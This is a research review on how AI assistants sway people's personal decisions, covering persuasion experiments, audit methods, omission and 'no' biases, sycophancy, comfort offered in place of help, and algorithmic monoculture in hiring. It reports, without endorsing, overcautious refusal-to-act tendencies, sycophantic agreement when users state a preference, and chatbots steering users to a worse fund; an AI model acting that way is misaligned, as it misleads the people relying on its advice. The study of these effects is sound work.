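An assistant that consistently favours one option has much more influence. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, people changed their answers 31% of the time after advice from an algorithm and 18% of the time after advice from other people. If this holds for personal advice, replacing a friend with an equally biased assistant would still increase the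 effect, because people give the assistant's advice more weight (w) than the friend's (w′).

Maier's human advisers were strangers who wrote about 65 words each, and a third of the people who received their advice didn't believe it came from a human. Advice from a sister or a family doctor would probably carry more weight. It is also unclear how many people have such an adviser. Only 22% of those seeking guidance from Claude mentioned support from elsewhere, though others may have had it without saying so. Refractor, a science news site, describes a study of 3,517 adults in 12 countries in which asking friends for advice ranked low compared with relying on oneself. People who prefer to decide alone may also discount an assistant's advice, but that advice would not be replacing a friend's.

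People who consult a professional as well as an assistant have another protection. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models a professional who anticipates what a client's AI will recommend and adjusts their own advice accordingly. In a simple version, a patient gives the assistant's advice a weight of w and the doctor's a weight of v. If the assistant's advice is tilted by b, the doctor can cancel the tilt by shifting their own advice by (w/v)b in the opposite direction. This shift is the same size as the assistant's tilt if the weights are equal, and twice as large if the patient trusts the doctor half as much as the assistant. One assistant's steady habit is easier to predict than the habits of many different friends, so professionals could learn to correct for it, though this would help only the people who consult them.

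Regular use of an assistant may gradually change whom people ask for advice. In the five-day Google DeepMind study, Akbulut and colleagues found that participants' reported willingness to take the chatbot's advice rose over the sessions. In two of the three groups, people became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. In the third group, whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire about them, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. These are self-reports from one week, and nobody has shown that participants stopped asking their friends. If they did, comparing the assistant with a friend would understate the assistant's long-run effect, because the friend would no longer be offering an opinion.

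### What people catch and what they miss

People do reject some advice because of its content. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave British participants everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people gave an opinion, read AI advice to take the selfish option, and answered again on a 100-point scale.

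Some people read sensible reasons for selling online, some read a recommendation that restated the problem without giving reasons, and some read nonsense, such as a claim that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price. The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish choice, while the nonsense moved them about 7 points away from it.

However, giving good reasons worked no better than giving none. *Justification optional*, a separate experiment with 1,269 people, found the same for advice from a chatbot and for advice that participants thought came from a human. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it. This check catches absurd advice but would probably miss a tilt towards one choice, because an assistant can always find a sensible reason to leave a job if it is encouraging, or to stay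 if it is cautious.

People didn't seem to discount advice from a chatbot that had advised them badly before, either. In the second experiment, some of the 490 participants first used a version that gave useless advice, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. They rated the chatbot far less trustworthy than participants who had first used a good version did. But when it then gave plausible advice about a dilemma, it influenced both groups equally. A user who has caught an assistant's mistakes may therefore still follow its next answer.

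### Which choices people hand over

People may also limit an assistant's influence by keeping the important decisions for themselves. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, looked for this pattern in 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a website where programmers compete to make the best predictions from a dataset.

Programs like these often need a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Many programmers use 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among the programs with a seed, the share that used 42 at least once rose from about 42% when ChatGPT launched in November 2022 to 91.9% by May 2026.

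The wording of the rest of the code also became more alike, especially in routine parts such as variable names and the commands for loading data and drawing charts. But Burtch found no overall convergence in the methods contestants used to solve the problem, and their use of machine-learning algorithms didn't become more alike. He suggests that people tell the assistant which method they want and leave the details to it, so the details converge on the assistant's defaults while the methods stay diverse.

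By this account, a worker might make up their own mind about quitting but let an assistant decide how much notice to give, what to say in the letter and how much to save first. The assistant's habits would then affect how people leave more than whether they leave. But if an assistant tells everyone to save six months' pay before resigning, many people who have already decided to go will stay for another year.

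Methods may converge too. Kaggle's rankings reward contestants for trying something different, an incentive that someone deciding how to leave a partner doesn't have. Burtch also found that methods were somewhat more alike in contests with more signs of AI-written code, though the link was about half as strong as for wording and did not appear in his other measure of variety. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which programmers who used an AI model clustered around a few dominant strategies on algorithm problems, while those without it spread out more evenly. The difference held even among correct solutions.

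People may also be changing which decisions they keep and which they delegate. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, distinguish between asking an assistant for a judgement or decision, which they call using it as an oracle, and asking for help in reaching one's own. They count "What should my fitness goals be?" as an oracle question, but not "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?"

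The researchers analysed 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude between December 2022 and August 2026. Among messages on personal, subjective matters, the odds that a given person asked an oracle question rose by about 40% a year. At that rate, someone who started by asking oracle questions in half of these messages would do so in 58% after one year and 66% after two. Requests for a decision became more common, while requests for options became less common.

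Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the type of request they made most often. Participants ranked asking for a decision third, but it was the most common type of request in their messages. After seeing the analysis, 19 said they intended to ask for judgements and decisions less often. These findings weaken the idea that people consciously keep the big choices for themselves.

But the 52 participants were unusual. They used AI regularly for personal matters, were willing to share years of chats, and were the only ones left of the 932 people who had started the survey. In WildChat, a much larger public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the overall share of oracle questions did not change significantly. The researchers also counted what people asked, and someone who asks an assistant to decide can still do the opposite.

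The same paper includes an experiment on whether people ask an assistant for decisions more readily than they ask a person. 520 people discussed a real decision about work or relationships with a partner labelled either as AI or as another participant, who was in fact an AI model playing a human. People asked for a judgement or decision in 20.0% of their messages to the partner labelled AI, compared with 11.1% of their messages to the one labelled human. Part of the difference may come from how the two partners talked, since they had different instructions. Still, the result suggests that people may leave more of a decision to an assistant than they would to a friend.

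### When the assistant acts for the user

All the protections above depend on a pause between hearing advice and acting on it. During that pause, people can discount the advice, ask a friend or not get round to acting. An assistant that can book, buy and transfer money on a user's behalf shortens or removes the pause.

Suppose a person reviews a fraction r of the choices such an assistant makes, gives its view the usual weight of w in those cases, and lets the rest go through. The average weight on the assistant's view is then

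1 − r(1 − w)

If a person reviews one choice in five and w is 0.3, the average weight is 0.86. With a tilt of a third of a standard deviation, an action as rare as resigning would rise from 2.3% to 4.4%, adding about 21,000 cases per million people instead of 6,000. Few people would let software resign for them, but more might let it cancel an insurance policy or move their savings.

People who make their own investments might move only a little over a third of the way towards what GPT-5.2 recommends, as the South Korean employees did with their AI-generated portfolios, but an assistant that managed the account itself could carry out the recommendations in full. The account's owner would then get more of the benefit, but also more of the flaws, such as the portfolio drift that GPT-5.2 left uncorrected.

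## Which way today's assistants lean

Most of the worked examples so far used an encouraging assistant, but only as an illustration. Researchers have tested whether real assistants encourage people, restrain them or simply agree with them, mostly by giving the assistants written dilemmas and counting the answers.

In some tests, models recommended doing nothing far more often than people did, while in others they readily took the user's side. The same model can do both, because its advice depends on whether the user has shown a preference. The advice can also depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the user asks "Should I leave?" or "Should I stay?"

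### How to measure a lean

A model can give different replies to the same question, so an auditor has to ask it many times to measure which way it leans. For example, the auditor might ask whether a worker should leave a steady but miserable job, and count how often the model recommends leaving. If the true rate is 50%, the rate measured from 100 replies will usually fall between 40% and 60%. More repeats improve the estimate for this dilemma only, so the auditor also needs to ask about many different dilemmas.

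The auditor then reverses the question. If p₁ is the share of replies that recommend leaving when the worker asks "Should I leave?", and p₂ is the share when the worker asks "Should I stay?", then

lean = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

effect of wording = (p₁ − p₂) / 2

Suppose p₁ is 30% and p₂ is 70%. The average is 50%, so the assistant doesn't lean towards either choice, but it tends to answer "no" however the question is worded. An auditor who asked only "Should I leave?" would mistake this habit for caution.

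Reversing the question doesn't change what happens if the worker does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) also varies the result of doing nothing. In one of its scenarios, a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and in the second, the friend will go ahead unless told to stop. Someone who thinks the deer should die would give the instruction in the first version and keep quiet in the second. Someone who does nothing in both shows *omission bias*, a preference for inaction itself, since the deer lives in the first version and dies in the second.

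An auditor could do the same with two versions of a job contract, one that renews automatically and one that ends unless the worker signs. An assistant that recommends staying in both versions favours the job. If it recommends letting the first contract renew and the second end, it favours doing nothing.

To test for agreement, the auditor compares a neutral question with versions in which the user wants to leave or wants to stay. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) show why both directions matter. On two of their three sets of questions, models responded significantly more to a push one way than to the same push the other way in about 40% of the cases where they had no detectable preference to begin with.

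The auditor also needs people to answer the same questions, because an assistant that recommends staying 70% of the time is not unusually cautious if friends would give that advice just as often.

Even the labels on the options can affect the result. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". One solution is to let the model reply in its own words, which is also closer to how people get advice, and have a second model record what it recommended. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) did this with two recording models, which agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored.

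### Doing nothing and answering "no"

The best-known evidence that assistants are overcautious comes from four studies in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). The models tested were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old.

**Study 1** compared the models with 285 people from a representative US sample on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices, and nine problems that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and more often than people did. In the other problems, they were more altruistic than people.

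A preference for inaction can easily be mistaken for altruism. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people, where staying is altruistic but also requires no change. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether it meant acting or doing nothing. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the models would choose inaction about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If a test included only questions where doing nothing was the altruistic choice, the models would appear almost always altruistic.

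Study 2 used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants. The omission bias appeared again, and most models tended to answer "no" whichever choice "no" stood for. People's answers changed much less with the wording.

Study 3 repeated the test with 491 people and everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, such as whether to leave an important call to help a roommate. The models showed both biases again. Reversing the question produced an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

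Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version Meta had fine-tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The original pretrained model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The biases therefore probably come from fine-tuning for chat, not from fine-tuning in general, at least in this family of models.

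Omission bias would push everyone in a population towards keeping things as they are, while a habit of answering "no" would push people away from whatever their question proposes. If people who want to leave tend to ask "Should I leave?" and people who want to stay tend to ask "Should I stay?", answering "no" would pull both groups towards the middle, which is the opposite of sycophancy's effect.

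### Do newer models have the same biases?

Huang tested the yes-no bias on ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million questions. In an ordinary yes-or-no question, the answer "yes" combines a word, a position on the page and a verdict. Huang separated these by changing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as "A" and "B". The results are on a scale from −1, the strongest possible pull towards "no", to +1, the strongest towards "yes".

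Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, scored −0.91, so it answered "no" almost regardless of what the question proposed. Of this score, −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position as the last option. With neutral labels, the model had no detectable tendency to reject what the question proposed. The bias might therefore largely disappear in ordinary conversation, where nobody supplies a list of answers.

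GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite problem. It scored only −0.08 on the yes-or-no questions, so it would have passed an ordinary audit. With neutral labels, it scored +0.42 in favour of whatever the question proposed. A bias towards the word "no" may have hidden this in the first test. A model like this could look agreeable to someone who asks "Should I leave?", even though they haven't said what they want.

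Lee and colleagues tested omission bias directly with 218 pairs of scenarios like the two versions of the deer story. The table shows how often each model chose inaction in both scenarios in a pair, action in both, or favoured the same outcome in both.

| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
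| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

In each model family with two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite bias, choosing action in both versions almost four times as often as inaction.

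These rates overstate how common the bias is, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which AI models representing different schools of moral philosophy disagreed. They expected such scenarios to encourage inaction. The average rate was about 30% on those scenarios and 17% on a random sample from the full set.

Another problem is that inaction always corresponded to the answer "no". A model strongly biased towards answering "no", like Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Huang's test, would therefore appear to have omission bias. *OMIT* also has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether these models are more cautious than the people they advise.

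### Advice to talk where Reddit says to leave

*Recognition Without Authorization*, by Tom van Nuenen of UC Berkeley, tests models on material closer to a person describing their marriage than moral dilemmas with two fixed options are. Van Nuenen had four models sort 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship advice forum into categories. The models also replied to each post without any instructions, and van Nuenen compared their replies with the post's top-voted substantial comment.

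In one post, a woman said her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top comment called this controlling and told her to "Start making an exit plan". GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling.

Van Nuenen measured this difference with a "leave ratio", the share of a reply's leaving and staying language that is about leaving. Leaving language includes words and phrases such as "break up" and "walk away", and staying language includes "communicate" and "compromise".

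| | All posts | Posts where at least 70% of comments leaned towards leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The models were less inclined than Reddit to advise leaving, even when they recognised harm. In the 891 posts where all four classified the situation as harmful, their average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for Reddit. The models' ratio was 0.28 on posts where none of them identified harm, so recognising harm changed their advice only a little.

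The measure is crude, since a reply that tells someone to communicate their decision and then leave would score 0.5. To check it, two people compared 50 pairs of replies and judged the human reply to be more in favour of leaving in 76% of cases. This is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

### Is Reddit a fair yardstick?

Van Nuenen chose this forum because its unusually blunt advice makes any difference easier to see, but does not treat that advice as correct. Readers vote for confident comments, and the comparison uses only the top-voted ones. The commenters hear one side of the story and never learn what happened next. They may also assume that the person can afford to move out.

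A sister or an old friend might recommend leaving much less often than top Reddit comments do. A model with half of Reddit's leave ratio could therefore be more cautious than a typical friend, equally cautious or less cautious. Although the study shows that these models lean towards staying compared with Reddit, it can't show which way they would shift the decisions of people who would otherwise have asked a friend.

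The posts with the strongest agreement don't fully solve this problem. Van Nuenen points out that the gap was largest there and argues that there is a limit to how directly the models will advise someone to act. But those posts were selected based on how often human commenters used the language of leaving, so a high human score was almost guaranteed. The models' average leave ratio rose too, from 0.30 to 0.46, and was about half of Reddit's in both cases.

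Commenters also agreed most on familiar kinds of story. Controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of the posts with the most agreement but only 8% of all posts. Commenters may agree because a case is clear or because the forum has a standard answer for it.

The first study by Cheung and colleagues used a representative sample, which makes it a better guide to ordinary opinion, and it also suggests that models are more cautious than people. But matching ordinary opinion may not be the right goal. If undecided people are too cautious, as Levitt's coin-toss experiment suggests, an assistant that matched them would be too cautious as well.

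### Replies that avoid the decision

An assistant can also hold people back without recommending that they stay, by sending them elsewhere or by offering sympathy and nothing else.

In *D2VBench*, Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one dilemma, a dealer whose family has sold toxic pesticides for three generations wants to switch to safer products, but farmers, relatives and competitors all object. The models answered in their own words, and two AI judges, one of which was also a tested model, matched each answer to one or more of four possible courses of action.

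Some answers matched none of them. Hao and colleagues read 100 of these and found that 62 referred the person to formal channels such as the police or the courts, while the other 38 offered moral principles without usable steps. They interpret the referrals as a way of avoiding risk and responsibility.

However, only 0.5% to 1.5% of each model's answers matched none of the options, so if the 100 were typical, about 0.6% of all answers were referrals of this kind. The total may be higher, since an answer that recommended an official channel could also match one of the four options. The researchers had told the models to discuss law, risk and responsibility, which may have encouraged referrals. Without replies from people, there is no way to tell whether the models made referrals too often.

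Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, tested whether models offer comfort in place of help. Suppose someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A useful reply might tell them to apply for unemployment benefits and work out their monthly spending, while an unhelpful one tells them to take their time and lean on friends. The researchers judged each reply by mentally deleting the supportive sentences and checking whether enough practical help remained.

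The 4,134 scored replies came from 18 models responding to 230 scenarios. The main measure covers the 130 scenarios in which an awkward fact, such as a missed deadline, ruled out the obvious answer.

| Model | Comfort or encouragement in place of help |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% |
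| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% |

The best recent models had almost eliminated this problem, but they sometimes made the opposite mistake. When people only wanted comfort, the seven leading models offered solutions about 8% of the time.

Half of the 130 scenarios involved an unworkable plan but no distress. GPT-4o-mini went along with the plan in 52% of these, which is an error of too much encouragement rather than too much caution. A model with a low score can still have a lean, because its practical advice can favour leaving or staying every time.

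### What training contributes

Companies train assistants to avoid harm, and an assistant might learn from this that the safest advice is to do nothing. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tested a version of this idea on decisions about money. They trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small model with little previous training of this kind, to be harmless, helpful, honest or all three.

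The original model mostly described itself as neutral about risk. The copy trained on all three qualities gave risk-averse answers 98% of the time. It invested less in a gamble than the original did, and put less money in shares when the alternative was government bonds. Telling it to enjoy risk did not easily reverse the change. When the researchers used the models to predict companies' investment from their earnings calls, the average score fell from 0.124 for the original to 0.050 for the copy trained to be harmless and 0.001 for the copy trained on all three qualities.

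Caution isn't always a mistake in these tests. The gamble offered equal chances of doubling the stake or losing it, so a person who refused it gave up nothing on average. Caution matters more in the choice between shares and bonds, because shares have usually earned more over long periods.

Today's assistants don't seem to have this reluctance to recommend shares. However training changed the way GPT-5.2 treats risk, its advice in Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation still moved people towards holding more shares than they do now.

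The effect of training also depends on what developers reward. Ariel and Laban compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 from successive stages of training. In scenarios that combined distress with an awkward fact, the model offered comfort instead of help 52.3% of the time, both before and after it learned to imitate example replies. After further training on pairs of better and worse replies, the rate fell to 13.8%. Training on people's preferences can make an assistant more willing to address a difficult decision, even though chat fine-tuning appears to have made Llama 3.1 more likely to recommend inaction.

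### Cautious until the user shows a preference

In *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?*, Cahyono and Subramanian (2025) found that the same models were both cautious and agreeable. They wrote 100 questions about breaking up, quitting a job, having children, moving and making risky investments. Five models answered each question on a scale from "no" to "yes", then received a follow-up message and answered again.

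When the models were asked for a clear decision or had their first answer questioned, they moved towards "no" more often than towards "yes". When told "I want to do it. Agree with me", most moved towards "yes". When told "I don't want to do it. Agree with me", almost all moved towards "no", and GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek did so more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed its answers when asked for a clear decision or for agreement.

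The models are old, and a message that demands agreement tests obedience as well as sycophancy. Blandfort and colleagues used gentler messages with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. On everyday dilemmas, adding one sentence in favour of an option changed how often the models chose it by about 15 points on average, compared with 2.5 points when the researchers reran the same question. The added sentences included emotional appeals and claims about other people's preferences, so the 15-point figure doesn't measure sycophancy alone.

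Messages meant to push the models toward one choice sometimes pushed them toward the other. When GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose which of two groups of people to save, this happened in 75% of the cases where a message had a significant effect. On everyday dilemmas, almost all of the models' significant changes were in the intended direction. Reasoning generally weakened the effect of the user's preference but strengthened the effect of examples in the prompt.

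A single audit can distinguish caution from agreement with the user. In this invented example, human advisers recommend leaving a job 50% of the time, and the table shows how often four assistants would do so. Each of the last two rows averages the results of asking "Should I leave?" and "Should I stay?"

| What the user writes | Cautious | Agreeable | Cautious and agreeable | Tends to answer "no" |
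|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I leave?" | 30% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| "Should I stay?" | 30% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Adds that they want to leave | 30% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Adds that they want to stay | 30% | 20% | 0% | 50% |

Three of the four assistants give the same result when asked "Should I leave?" Reversing the question identifies the one that tends to answer "no", and adding a preference separates the purely cautious assistant from the one that is also agreeable. The latter's caution is 20 points, which is how far the average of its first two rows falls below the human advisers' rate. Its agreeableness is 30 points, which is half the difference between its last two rows.

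In the model of shared advice, an assistant like this could combine a negative tilt with exaggeration, so its effect would depend on who asks. If nobody reveals a preference, it recommends leaving 30% of the time. If everyone reveals one and 80% want to leave, it recommends leaving 48% of the time (80% of 60%). In the second case, the overall rate in real conversations would show almost no sign of its caution. Testing it only with neutral questions would miss its tendency to agree with users.

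This could explain much of the apparent conflict between the studies. Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas mostly gave the models nobody to agree with, whereas people in a quarrel usually make clear whose side they want the assistant to take. Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic about twice as often when users pushed back also fits this explanation. But none of these studies ran the full audit on a current assistant, with questions about people's own lives, both wordings, both preferences and a human comparison group.

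### Differences between models, versions and languages

Assistants differ widely in how they lean, and a single figure would hide this. In van Nuenen's study, DeepSeek's leave ratio was nearly twice GPT-4.1-nano's. The same model can also behave differently depending on its settings, so two people using the same assistant may get advice that leans differently. Huang found that every bias was small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, but that with reasoning off, the word, its position and the label all influenced the model at once.

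Updates can change a model's habits quickly. The rate at which models offered comfort or encouragement instead of help fell from 32.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 2.3% for GPT-5.4-mini. But newer models are not always less biased. Some of the newest models in Huang's test had the strongest tendency to affirm what the question proposed.

Language also matters. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) translated 600 questions about family, friends, relationships and work from an English-language forum into 12 other languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then chose between confronting the problem directly, withdrawing, and taking a gentler approach such as mediation or compromise.

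| | English | Average of the other 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Confront | 34.1% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw | 13.9% | 13.5% |
| Gentler approach | 52.0% | 57.6% |

If a million people asked such questions in English and another million in the other languages, about 53,000 fewer in the second group would get advice to confront someone. When the models answered in English as if they were native speakers of the other languages, they advised confrontation 32.3% of the time, so an auditor who tested only in English would miss most of the difference.

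Some of the difference between languages may come from machine translation, which preserved the meaning of the questions less well in Japanese than in Spanish. Won and Hu also had no answers from people who speak these languages. If a gentler approach suits Korean families better than American ones, the models may be adapting sensibly. But they might also be gentler with Korean speakers whether or not it suits them, and we could only find out which by comparing the models with Korean advisers.

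## What happens when one person's choice affects another's

An audit gives an assistant one person's dilemma at a time and checks whether the answer suits that person. But jobs, flats and places on a course are limited, so advice that would suit any one person can be bad for everyone if enough people follow it. Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's treatment, here the advice they get, changes another person's outcome.

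Most of the evidence on this comes from theory or simulation. The main exceptions are a set of real job applications and an experiment that compared AI models with people.

### A thousand job-seekers and ten towns

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and each of ten towns has 100 openings. There is a job for everyone, but each person has to pick a town without knowing where the others are going.

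If they all choose independently and at random, each town gets 100 people on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5. Some towns get too many people and others too few. The average overflow is about 0.4 standard deviations, or 3.8 people per town, so about 38 people across the ten towns find no place.

Now suppose one town pays slightly better, and an assistant sends 300 people there. The other 700 spread evenly over all ten towns, 70 to each. The favoured town gets 370 people for its 100 openings, so 270 people don't get a job there, while 270 jobs elsewhere stay empty. If the town fills its jobs at random, about 51 of those 270 people never asked the assistant and missed out because of advice it gave to others.

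The advice is sound for the first person who gets it, so a test with one job-seeker would show no problem. But for every ten people who follow it, nine more people end up without a place. Once 42 people follow it, with everyone else spread evenly, as many people miss out as if all 1,000 had chosen at random.

A shared adviser can also do better than chance. If the assistant counted how many people it sent to each town and stopped at 100, nobody would miss out, which a thousand friends advising separately could hardly arrange. The damage comes from giving many people the same answer without keeping count. The damage also depends on how easily people can try again, since the 270 could still fill the empty jobs if they could afford a second move.

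### When two firms share a better ranking

Shared advice can do harm even when every place gets filled. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring in which two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms agree on what makes a good candidate but can't observe quality directly, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose errors are independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

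The proof needs two conditions:

- **Preference for the first position:** when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The firm that hires second then gains from having its own list.
- **Preference for weaker competition:** the firm that hires second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

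If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt, whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people if neither adopted it.

In a small example of this, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that always meets both conditions. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

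| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm chooses, so both adopt it and each gets 2.236. If both had kept their evaluators, each would have got 2.241. When the firms share a ranking, the one that hires second takes the runner-up from a list whose errors have already affected the first hire. An independent ranking would give it a separate assessment of the remaining candidates.

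The loss in this example is only about 0.25%, and it occurs when the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm does better with its evaluator, and above it, both firms are better off sharing the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples also show modest losses. The loss is about 4% in one example, and in another, each of three firms gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Their conditions can also fail. Under another standard ranking model, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

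Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) later proved, in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, that firms choosing their rankings selfishly still get at least half of the best possible total. This holds for any number of firms, provided no candidate has negative value and each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings can be systematically wrong, there may be no limit to the loss. Losing half would still be a large loss, but it is a worst case and not an estimate.

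People who ask the same AI assistant which flat to rent or which course to apply for may end up competing for the same ones, and those who miss their first choice may fall back on the same second choice.

But the firms in the model follow their rankings completely, whereas people typically move only part of the way towards the advice they get. The firms also agree on who is best, while people differ in which flats they want. Many personal decisions also involve little competition. For example, one person leaving a partner doesn't stop anyone else from leaving theirs.

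### When the same people lose every time

Kleinberg and Raghavan counted the loss to employers. For applicants, the worry is that an algorithm which wrongly rejects someone once will reject them everywhere. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this *outcome homogenisation* and measured it with a ratio:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere / share expected if failures were independent

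If three firms each reject 40% of applicants independently, all three will reject 6.4% of people. If they actually reject 16%, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 2.5.

The researchers then trained simple models on standard datasets, such as records of German loans. Models trained on exactly the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same source. The two groups' error rates were nearly identical, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the difference. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch shared the most failures. These were benchmark experiments with no real applicants.

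In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) later analyzed 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that screened candidates with online games from the same company, pymetrics. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got a negative recommendation for all four. Of those who applied to ten, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. Given each position's rejection rate, both figures were higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study, researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and the pattern of rejections matched what would be expected from independent decisions.

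The researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so some of the repeated rejections could have been justified. Applicants' game results also stayed on file for 330 days, so different models often scored the same performance. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant got a positive recommendation from at least 52. But in a simulation where people applied only to positions related to their earlier ones, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

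Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question whether this leaves more people without work. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) If the number of jobs and applicants is fixed and every job gets filled, a shared algorithm changes which people end up jobless, but not how many. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by the next, since the first firm's runner-up may be the next firm's top choice once the first firm has hired its own.

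Their argument assumes that the jobs get filled, and they acknowledge that searches can fail when firms all pursue the same candidates. The ten towns have the same problem on the applicants' side, which leaves 270 people without jobs and 270 jobs unfilled. Advice also differs from hiring because one person can get a correct answer without taking anything from another. If every assistant misreads the same rare symptom, everyone who has it is worse off and nobody else gains.

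### Can assistants send people different ways?

The crowding would disappear if assistants gave different people different answers when they had reason to. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can do this in an experiment with 301 Americans and 16 models. The people and models answered 12 open questions, such as naming any city in the world. One group only had to give a valid answer, another had to match an unseen partner, and the third had to avoid matching. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models' instructions only described the reward.

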